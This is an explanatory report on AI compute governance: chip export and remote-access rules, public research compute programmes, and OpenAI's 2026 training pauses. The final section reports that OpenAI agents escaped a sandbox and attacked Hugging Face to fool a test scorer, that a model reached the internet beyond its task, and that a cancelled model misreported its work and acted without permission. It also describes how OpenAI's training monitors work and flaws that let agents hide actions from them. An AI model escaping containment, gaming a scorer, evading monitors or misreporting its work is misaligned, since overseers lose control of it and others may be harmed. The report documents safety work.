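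### Renting a chip that stays abroad

An export licence applies to a physical object, but a company can train a model on chips it uses remotely. Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia buys 10,000 H100s and rents them to a company in Shanghai. The company can send its software and training data over the internet and download the finished model while the chips stay in Malaysia.

For years BIS appeared to allow cloud providers to rent advanced chips to Chinese customers. Its guidance on cloud computing stated that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China,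 but much of the demand came from data centres that rented to Chinese customers.

BIS closed most of this gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

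12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts the limit at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. Both figures can be right, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more than twice the TPP of an H100.

If each H100 performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 758 of them perform about 9.6×10^24 FLOP in a year. A Chinese company that stayed just within the limit would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. It could still train smaller models, run experiments and serve customers. Several data centres count as one if they share work over a network, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading a single run over linked sites.

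The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that begins renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs its own authorisation, even if it bought the chips legally years ago. Data centres that were already renting above that amount have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain who owns those customers, the exporter must resolve this before it ships anything.

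BIS also imposed a licence requirement on chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on each transaction.

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of these controls. Congress gave it power over exports of goods, software and technology, but renting out computing is a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed that bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

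BIS now holds that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, when a rule restricted shipments "for an entity" headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads this phrase as having always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing. BIS advises companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. BIS's earlier guidance and its support for new legislation would give those companies a reasonable defence.

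### What a cloud provider can see

A limit on renting chips depends on cloud providers knowing their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the proposal by the time Biden left office. The November 2026 rule obtains similar information by requiring foreign data centres that want American chips to check their customers and show the exporter that they did.

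Providers already have a good deal of data for billing and for running their equipment. Among this data, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists a customer's chip types and chip-hours, how the chips are connected, their power use and the network traffic. An identity check adds the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose.

A provider can use a customer's bill to estimate the largest model the customer could have trained. At $3 an hour, $3 million buys a million H100-hours, enough for about 1.4×10^24 FLOP. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without having to look at the customer's data or code.

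It is much harder to tell what the computing is for. Software using only data on power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work over several providers. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could show only that someone was training a model, not what the model was for, because a translation system and a model for planning cyberattacks can use the same chips for the same number of hours at the same cost.

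Parts of the November rule require this kind of knowledge. BIS exempts computing that a Chinese company uses only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The provider has to file a report to use the exemption, but it will usually have to rely on the customer's account of what the system does. The limit also applies if a customer from another country is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company, an arrangement that neither an ownership check nor a bill would reveal.

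A customer can also rent from several unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each. No provider sees the total unless someone combines their records. Splitting rentals works better for experiments and for serving users than for one large training run, which needs fast connections between the chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Customer checks do little against smugglers, who buy chips through front companies and ship them to China. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached a prohibited country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the owner or location signals from the chip.

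The location check would rely on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds, the message spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 400 km. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A quick answer therefore rules out China, but a slow one proves little because the network may have been congested. The check also does not reveal who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent one in Singapore without affecting the result.

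The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's objection by announcing on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

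Inspections are less technically demanding, but their value depends on how they are carried out. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes a March 2026 version of the bill that allows "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that owners could move or hide chips before an expected inspection, and would prefer surprise visits like those at nuclear sites. The March version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements.

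Congress may pass the bill within weeks. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 4 December) reported that the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They also agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales and remote access, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

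| Measure | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Licences for data centres that rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit legal power over rented computing | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limits on remote access | Agreed for the defence bill |
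| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on exported chips | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, including from allies | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Cloud know-your-customer rule | Identity checks on foreign customers of American clouds | Proposed in January 2024; not adopted under Biden |

If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, its provisions on overseas data centres could settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority over future rentals, but they would not determine whether BIS is right about rentals since 2023.

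### Evidence on the effect

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes chip smuggling as large-scale, but nobody can count the smuggled chips directly. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to infer it from reported cases and other indirect evidence. If the smugglers took 140,000 chips, and all were H100s in one cluster, the chips could complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. In practice, smuggled chips go to many buyers, few of whom could assemble a cluster of that size.

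Renting may have been a larger source of computing than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $40,000 a chip, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million chips. This is only a forecast, and some of the lost sales would have gone to customers with no link to China, but it suggests that controlling only physical shipments had left a very large gap.

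China's own production is small by comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, so he had a reason to prefer a low estimate. But even several times that output would have been less than the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone had access to at the end of 2025. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong, if that number is right, would add more computing power than Huawei would produce in three years at the rate Kessler gave.

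It is harder to work out how much the controls have delayed Chinese models. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, measured by when they reached the same score on its capabilities index. Money, data and talent also affect this lag, and nobody can observe how long it would have been without the controls. Chinese companies can also shorten the lag by distilling American models.

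The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rule, but BIS banned the chip a year later. A company limited to 758 rented chips of the same speed could repeat DeepSeek's two-month run in about five months. The November threshold would therefore delay a model like V3 but not prevent it, while a run thirty times as large would take more than twelve years on those 758 chips.

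### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters see computing power as the main advantage the United States has over China in AI. China has plenty of electricity and engineers, and its companies publish strong open models, but it cannot yet make enough advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the remote-access rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". On this view, the controls are worthwhile even if they don't stop Chinese development, because the United States has more time to prepare its defences if each generation of Chinese models arrives later and Chinese developers can run fewer copies.

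Nvidia has long argued that the controls cost American companies money without achieving much. China once provided at least a fifth of its data-centre revenue, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge after Washington restricted sales in April 2025, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion. This argument is weak while chips are scarce. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors in November that the new rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. The controls would reduce total revenue if demand elsewhere slowed.

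A more serious objection is that the controls push China to develop substitutes. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own chips after 2022 and that Huawei's Ascend 910C made significant progress. American officials approved the H200 partly because they hoped Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's hardware. If those developers switch permanently to Chinese chips, the United States loses both the sales and its influence over what they can train.

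GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* replies that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington offered, which supports this reply. Selling more chips is therefore unlikely to end China's drive for independence. The earlier bans may well have strengthened that drive, but lifting them now would not undo it.

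The burdens on other countries are easier to see. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence to buy advanced chips, while an American competitor can build nearby without one if its supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight warn that chip designers in countries such as Israel face immediate disruption because they cannot qualify for a simpler form of approval. BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. The affected countries had no vote on the rule, although The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia is introducing its own requirement for data centres to disclose chip imports and power use. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures, which could also hurt companies outside the United States.

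Customers also lose some privacy. Data centres have to collect information about who owns and controls their clients, and exporters need enough of it to satisfy BIS. A list of remote users or a map of a company's chips could reveal trade secrets, and foreign buyers may distrust hardware that reports its location to an American company. Egan and Heim's approach of counting chip-hours would limit the intrusion, but stricter enforcement creates pressure to collect more, since chip-hours alone don't show whether a job is permitted.

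The controls also depend little on whether a particular training run is safe. An American company can buy 100,000 chips without showing BIS a safety plan, while a Chinese university may need a licence to buy a few, even for research on making models safer.

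## Public computing for research: the British and American programmes

Governments can also decide who gets advanced chips by lending them out. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) give researchers free time on chips that few universities could afford. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026). Because a public provider controls access to its machines, it can attach conditions to their use without a new law.

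### Capacity, money and power

AIRR has two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The University of Cambridge's Zenith opened to its first users in August 2026 and uses newer AMD chips. The government will have invested over £350 million in the two by 2030, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, guidance from UKRI, Britain's main research funder. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) describes a sixfold upgrade at Cambridge. If the whole £36 million went on chips at an assumed £30,000 each, Zenith would have about 1,200, equivalent to roughly 3,000 H100s.

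NAIRR matches researchers with machines at universities and national laboratories, and with cloud credits and software that companies donate. It has no supercomputer of its own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 under Executive Order 14110. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, as Government Executive (2026) reported, but the NSF is now making it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the programme. The award pays for coordination and support and cannot be used to buy chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

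*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the publicly funded machines. They have 1,360 H100-class chips and about 900 older A100s, each roughly a third as fast, for a total of about 1,650 H100-equivalents. The total excludes donated credits and some older or unusual chips. But the host centres also lend these machines to other users, so NAIRR's share is smaller than this total.

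Both programmes have far less computing power than Colossus 2, a single company's cluster of roughly 770,000 GPUs. Even if each of those GPUs counted as only one H100, AIRR would have about 1 per cent of the site's computing power and NAIRR 0.2 per cent. The example run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months.

Their electricity use is correspondingly small. At the 1.5 kW per chip assumed earlier, Isambard-AI would draw about 8 MW, less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's capacity. The NAIRR machines would draw about 3 MW in total, and each host centre arranges its own supply.

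The UK government has promised £1 billion to expand public AI computing twenty-fold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the one cluster in the example run. In the United States, a $457 million computing facility in Texas should open in the 2027 fiscal year. The NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but this will mainly fund coordination and training, and regional partners will have to provide most of the machines.

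California and the European Union have similar plans. California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027, but building it depends on state budget funding. By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. The EU also wants several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

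### The proposal for tiered access

AIRR grew out of an official review of Britain's computing needs, published in 2023. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues supported the plan in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, but complained that the review had only one short paragraph on the risks of computing-intensive AI and no recommendations for dealing with them. The group came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a Cambridge research centre and OpenAI. Several members later worked with Sastry on the case for compute governance.

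The response proposes that "access to larger amounts of compute comes with additional requirements". Researchers who wanted a few chips would apply as usual, while those who wanted a great many would also have to demonstrate responsible use or let outsiders examine the resulting system. The response does not specify how large the tiers should be or who would examine the systems.

A funder can introduce such a condition more easily than a legislature can introduce a licence, because nobody has a right to free chips. But the condition would bind only those who accept the chips. Britain's largest recent awards were worth about $4.2 million at $3 per chip-hour, so a well-funded company that disliked the conditions could rent the chips commercially. Tiered access would therefore mostly constrain academics and small firms, who are the least likely to train a frontier model.

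Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted the programme to give academics access to models companies had already trained. If the aim is to scrutinise frontier models, this may be cheaper and more direct than helping universities build their own.

### One application, from first test to award

Suppose that a British university team wants to find out whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its developer removes certain texts from the training data. The team plans to train 40 small models on different selections of text, each with 3 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

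| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 6 × (3×10^9) × (3×10^11) | 5.4×10^21 FLOP |
| Chip time for one model | 5.4×10^21 ÷ (1.44×10^18 per chip-hour) | 3,750 chip-hours |
| Chip time for 40 models | 40 × 3,750 | 150,000 chip-hours |
| With tests and failed jobs | 150,000 + 30,000 | 180,000 chip-hours |

The team first applies through the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months. A member of the delivery team checks whether the project is new, what it will produce and whether it supports government priorities. UKRI then sorts applications into three tiers, giving chips to the top tier first and priority to newcomers. If there are too few chips, it chooses partly by lot. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. The team trains two pilot models and measures how fast they run. It can request another 5,000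 chip-hours once it has used 90 per cent of its award.

The team needs a scheme with larger allocations for the full study. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project, from a total of 8 million, and closed on 17 July. It covered AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. It did not list AI safety, so the team would have had to present its study as work on algorithms or data for science.

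Applicants to this call review one another's proposals. Each receives up to five from a separate pool, so that the scores they give cannot affect their own ranking. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline. Reviewers judge the expected results, the project's ambition, whether it needs more computing, and how the team will handle ethical and responsible research. UKRI again uses tiers and a partial lottery before making the final decision.

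If the team wins, it receives an offer letter and accepts the terms by logging in. Its 180,000 hours would be enough to run about 21 chips nonstop for a year and cost $540,000 at $3 an hour. UKRI sets quotas so that no project uses its hours all at once, and can interrupt the work for urgent national needs.

An American team would follow a similar path. It could test its code on a start-up allocation, which NAIRR reviews within two weeks, and then submit a proposal of up to three pages. At least two experts would review the proposal, and a committee with a representative of every provider would then match the project with a machine. The team would get a decision within three months, wait another one to three weeks for its accounts and have to finish within a year. Most applicants come from universities, non-profits and public bodies, but Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*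 also lists start-ups and small businesses with federal grants as eligible. Britain admits companies of any size to its Gateway route.

*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that NAIRR had received more than 600 requests by April 2025 and approved 350. That is under 60 per cent, though some requests were presumably still under review. The approval rate also overstates how much of the demand NAIRR met, because the matching committee can give a project less than it asked for. When NAIRR announced its first 35 projects in 2024, the NSF's director said that 50 had passed review but there were not enough resources for all of them. The UKRI guidance gives no success rate, but UKRI's use of a lottery suggests that it does not have enough chips for every good proposal.

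### Which conditions the programmes adopted

| Condition | AIRR | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | Responsible research is one of four criteria in the large call, but not a Gateway criterion | Not among the review criteria |
| Security | Research-security principles; two-step login on Zenith | Citizenship rules on a few machines; separate facilities for sensitive data |
| Energy reporting | Not among the criteria | Not among the criteria |
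| Publication | Cambridge asks users to credit Zenith | Teams must make their results openly available |
| Follow-up | Usage quotas | Progress reports |

Britain has adopted a weak form of tiered access. Applicants for the largest awards must answer a question about responsible research, which Gateway applicants do not have to answer. But rival applicants, who may be experts in fusion or materials, judge the answers, and the criteria do not require anyone to test the finished model. NAIRR's reviewers consider whether a project fits the programme, is feasible and needs the resources. Applicants must justify the number of chip-hours in detail, but they do not have to show that what they produce will be safe.

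UKRI has released computing in stages before. On an earlier route for awards of 50,000 to 150,000 hours, it treated the first month as a trial for newcomers, according to Startup Mag. A team received the rest of its hours only after showing that its project could use the chips well, for example by consuming at least 10,000 hours. UKRI could similarly withhold a risky project's later hours until someone had examined its first models. This would be easier to enforce than a promise in an application, since the team would need the remaining hours.

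Both programmes can enforce their rules by closing an account. They have a harder time enforcing duties that fall due after a team has used its computing time, such as NAIRR's requirement to publish. They could refuse the team's next application, but a team that did not need more computing would lose little.

The US Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) is a bill that would give NAIRR a legal basis. According to BillTrack50, NAIRR's management office would be responsible for research security and could charge fees, with a free tier. The bill went to committee on 29 April 2026.

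### Participation and safety research

NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, which suggests that it reaches well beyond the richest universities. But an award helps only if the researcher can use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten academic access programmes, including NAIRR, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. She also describes her own award of a 25-seat AI workspace. Her university required a review even of free tools, and 18 days after requesting one, she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case and concerns software, but a small college without staff to review such awards could easily lose months of a one-year allocation.

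The programmes support some independent safety research. Dillon (2024) reported that NAIRR's first call was for work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Antypas lists projects on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and on whether compressed language models remain reliable. The NSF also funds a system that lets scientists examine and alter the internal workings of very large models.

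The largest British award could support a serious model, if not a leading one. Its 1.4 million hours are half the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3. They provide about 2×10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the example run, so critics can argue that public computing is too small to matter at the frontier. Much safety research, however, involves no large training run. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form and fit on 16 H100s. A Gateway award could run a copy for 26 days while researchers studied it.

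More chips would not help researchers who want to study a model that its developer keeps private. NAIRR offers model services from OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly as Whittlestone and colleagues suggested for Britain, but this access usually lets outsiders query a model, not inspect its parameters. Companies still decide how much of their computing goes to safety work on unreleased models.

Jack Clark of Anthropic told a congressional committee that NAIRR should reserve part of its resources each year for "a small number of big-ticket projects". Such projects would make its research more relevant to frontier models, but one example run would use as many chip-hours as nearly 7,000 full Gateway awards. For safety research, a few projects in the million-hour range seem a better compromise than a public attempt to match AI companies.

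Another objection is that taxpayers are subsidising chip makers and cloud firms. Britain pays Nvidia, AMD and their partners for hardware, and ITPro reported that AMD planned to invest £2 billion in the country while supplying the publicly funded Zenith. But the £350 million for both machines, spread over years, is about a fifth of what Nvidia reportedly earned in one quarter from H200s and related products in China. Buying from two chip makers also reduces Britain's dependence on either. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, programs written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, generally run unchanged on Zenith.

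British companies that use AIRR must pay part of the project's cost. For industrial research by a small firm, free computing can make up at most 70 per cent of the project's eligible costs. If UKRI valued 1.4 million hours at $3 each, the project would have to cost at least $6 million, of which the firm would pay $1.8 million.

In the United States, companies donate resources to the programme, and the greater danger is dependence on these donors. By January 2026 the cloud services that Nvidia, Amazon and Google provided to it were "on pause". The House version of the bill to make NAIRR permanent would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new federal money. Donors also sit on the committee that matches projects with machines. Researchers can hide their proposals from companies by asking only for government resources, but a team that wants to test a donor's model may need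 that donor's help.

Public computing could also let more people build dangerous models. For general-purpose models this is a minor concern, because even the largest British award is a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and commercial clouds already rent far more to customers they have checked. The concern is greater for biological models, because a training run at Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for them takes only about 70,000 chip-hours. The British call offered up to twenty times that amount and named engineering biology as a priority. NAIRR's rule that results must be openly available helps other scientists check them, but it could also make a hazardous biological model available to anyone. A tier based on the kind of model as well as the number of hours would catch such projects and leave most other applications as simple as they are now.

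## OpenAI's suspended training runs in 2026

Public computing programmes can stop a risky project by closing its account, but a company with its own chips usually has to stop itself. OpenAI did so several times between July and October 2026. It suspended RL training of its newest models, held back its largest planned run and cancelled the release of a finished model. No court or regulator had ordered any of this.

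### Risks before release

In RL training, unlike pretraining, a model may run programs, use software tools and work with other copies of itself to get better at such tasks. It makes a great many attempts. If one attempt in a million led to a harmful action outside the assigned task, a run with 20 million attempts would produce about 20 such actions before any customer had used the model.

Training can also make bad behaviour more common. A model that gets a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, becomes more likely to cheat again. Developers therefore run its attempts in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, because it is less certain then that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended.

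Someone could also steal an unfinished model. The parameters of the example model in the first section would take $208 million of chip time to produce, but they would take up only about 1,000 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so a thief could copy them onto a few disks. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing parameters from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. Pausing a run does little to prevent theft, because the parameters stay on the company's servers.

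Staff often start using a model before testing is finished. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

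The law has mostly dealt with later stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its response to the Californian and EU rules, applies risk assessments to models released to outsiders and only in some cases to internal use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging "during AI development itself".

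### The pauses, from July to October

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four services that OpenAI has not named. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attacks on Hugging Face in an effort to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity test (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*). The model behind the attack was an internal research model in reinforcement learning training that OpenAI had never intended to release.

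On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the software environments for its training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

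On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets its danger levels, defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had played no part in the July attack.

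On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training. During the pause, the company strengthened and tested its research environments and monitored more of the activity in them. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold at the time of the disclosure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained suspended. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra was indeed Critical, the first of its models at that level.

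On 20 September, another internal model in training gained limited access to the internet and consulted an outside chatbot, which was not part of its task. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed and staff were confused about what had happened. OpenAI then suspended RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days.

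In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to OpenAI, Astra was not one of the models in the September pause.

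These measures left a good deal of computing untouched:

| Measure | What stopped | What it did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| July restrictions | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Jobs that OpenAI had reviewed and secured |
| Two-week pause | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Pretraining |
| Astra restrictions from 7 August | Astra work without the stricter controls | Astra work that met them |
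| Hold until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Services for customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release | Further RL training from the same base model |

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected users but saved no computing, because OpenAI had already trained the model. The company hopes to use the same base model for later versions, so it may not have wasted the pretraining.

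### The conditions for starting again

OpenAI had no single test for ending the August pauses. It required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and network controls designed so that one failure alone would not give a model internet access. The strictest controls applied to Astra and to all cybersecurity work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first because the restrictions had stopped some of the work needed to find out whether the models were safe.

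Monitoring became compulsory for all RL training and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the training or evaluation.

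The September incident was an early test of this rule. The detectors apparently worked, but people and software did not stop the run in time. If the alert was in the top category, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours. The incident came only 23 days after OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough to restart its largest run.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, it had set teams of its own agents the task of escaping from the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another when they should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, reported them to the makers of the affected software and tightened its network restrictions.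 One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data.

The researchers had given the agents code and hints, so the tests probably challenged the defences more than an ordinary training run would. OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it. This does not rule out that a capable model could find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. OpenAI also accepts that future models may discover other gaps.

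Frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. The clusters keep some network connections they need to operate, so their isolation depends on software and settings as well as physical disconnection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In September, most of the delay came before anyone gave the instruction, so the automatic stop matters more than the speed of a manual halt.

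Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

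### What the pauses and the monitoring cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a sum. Leaving the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example idle for two weeks would cost about $101 million in rent. OpenAI probably lost less than that for each such cluster, because it could use the chips to train other models or serve customers. For the same reason, a pause saves little electricity. The larger loss is time, which matters a great deal because OpenAI's competitors release a new model every few months.

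Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated in August that it took roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it covered, although the figure varied widely between jobs. The percentage applies to the computing a model uses to produce its attempts, and the rest of the training run does not count. Suppose that an RL run takes 69 million chip-hours, as many as the example run, and that 60 per cent of them go on generating attempts:

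69 million × 0.6 × 0.2 ≈ 8.3 million chip-hours

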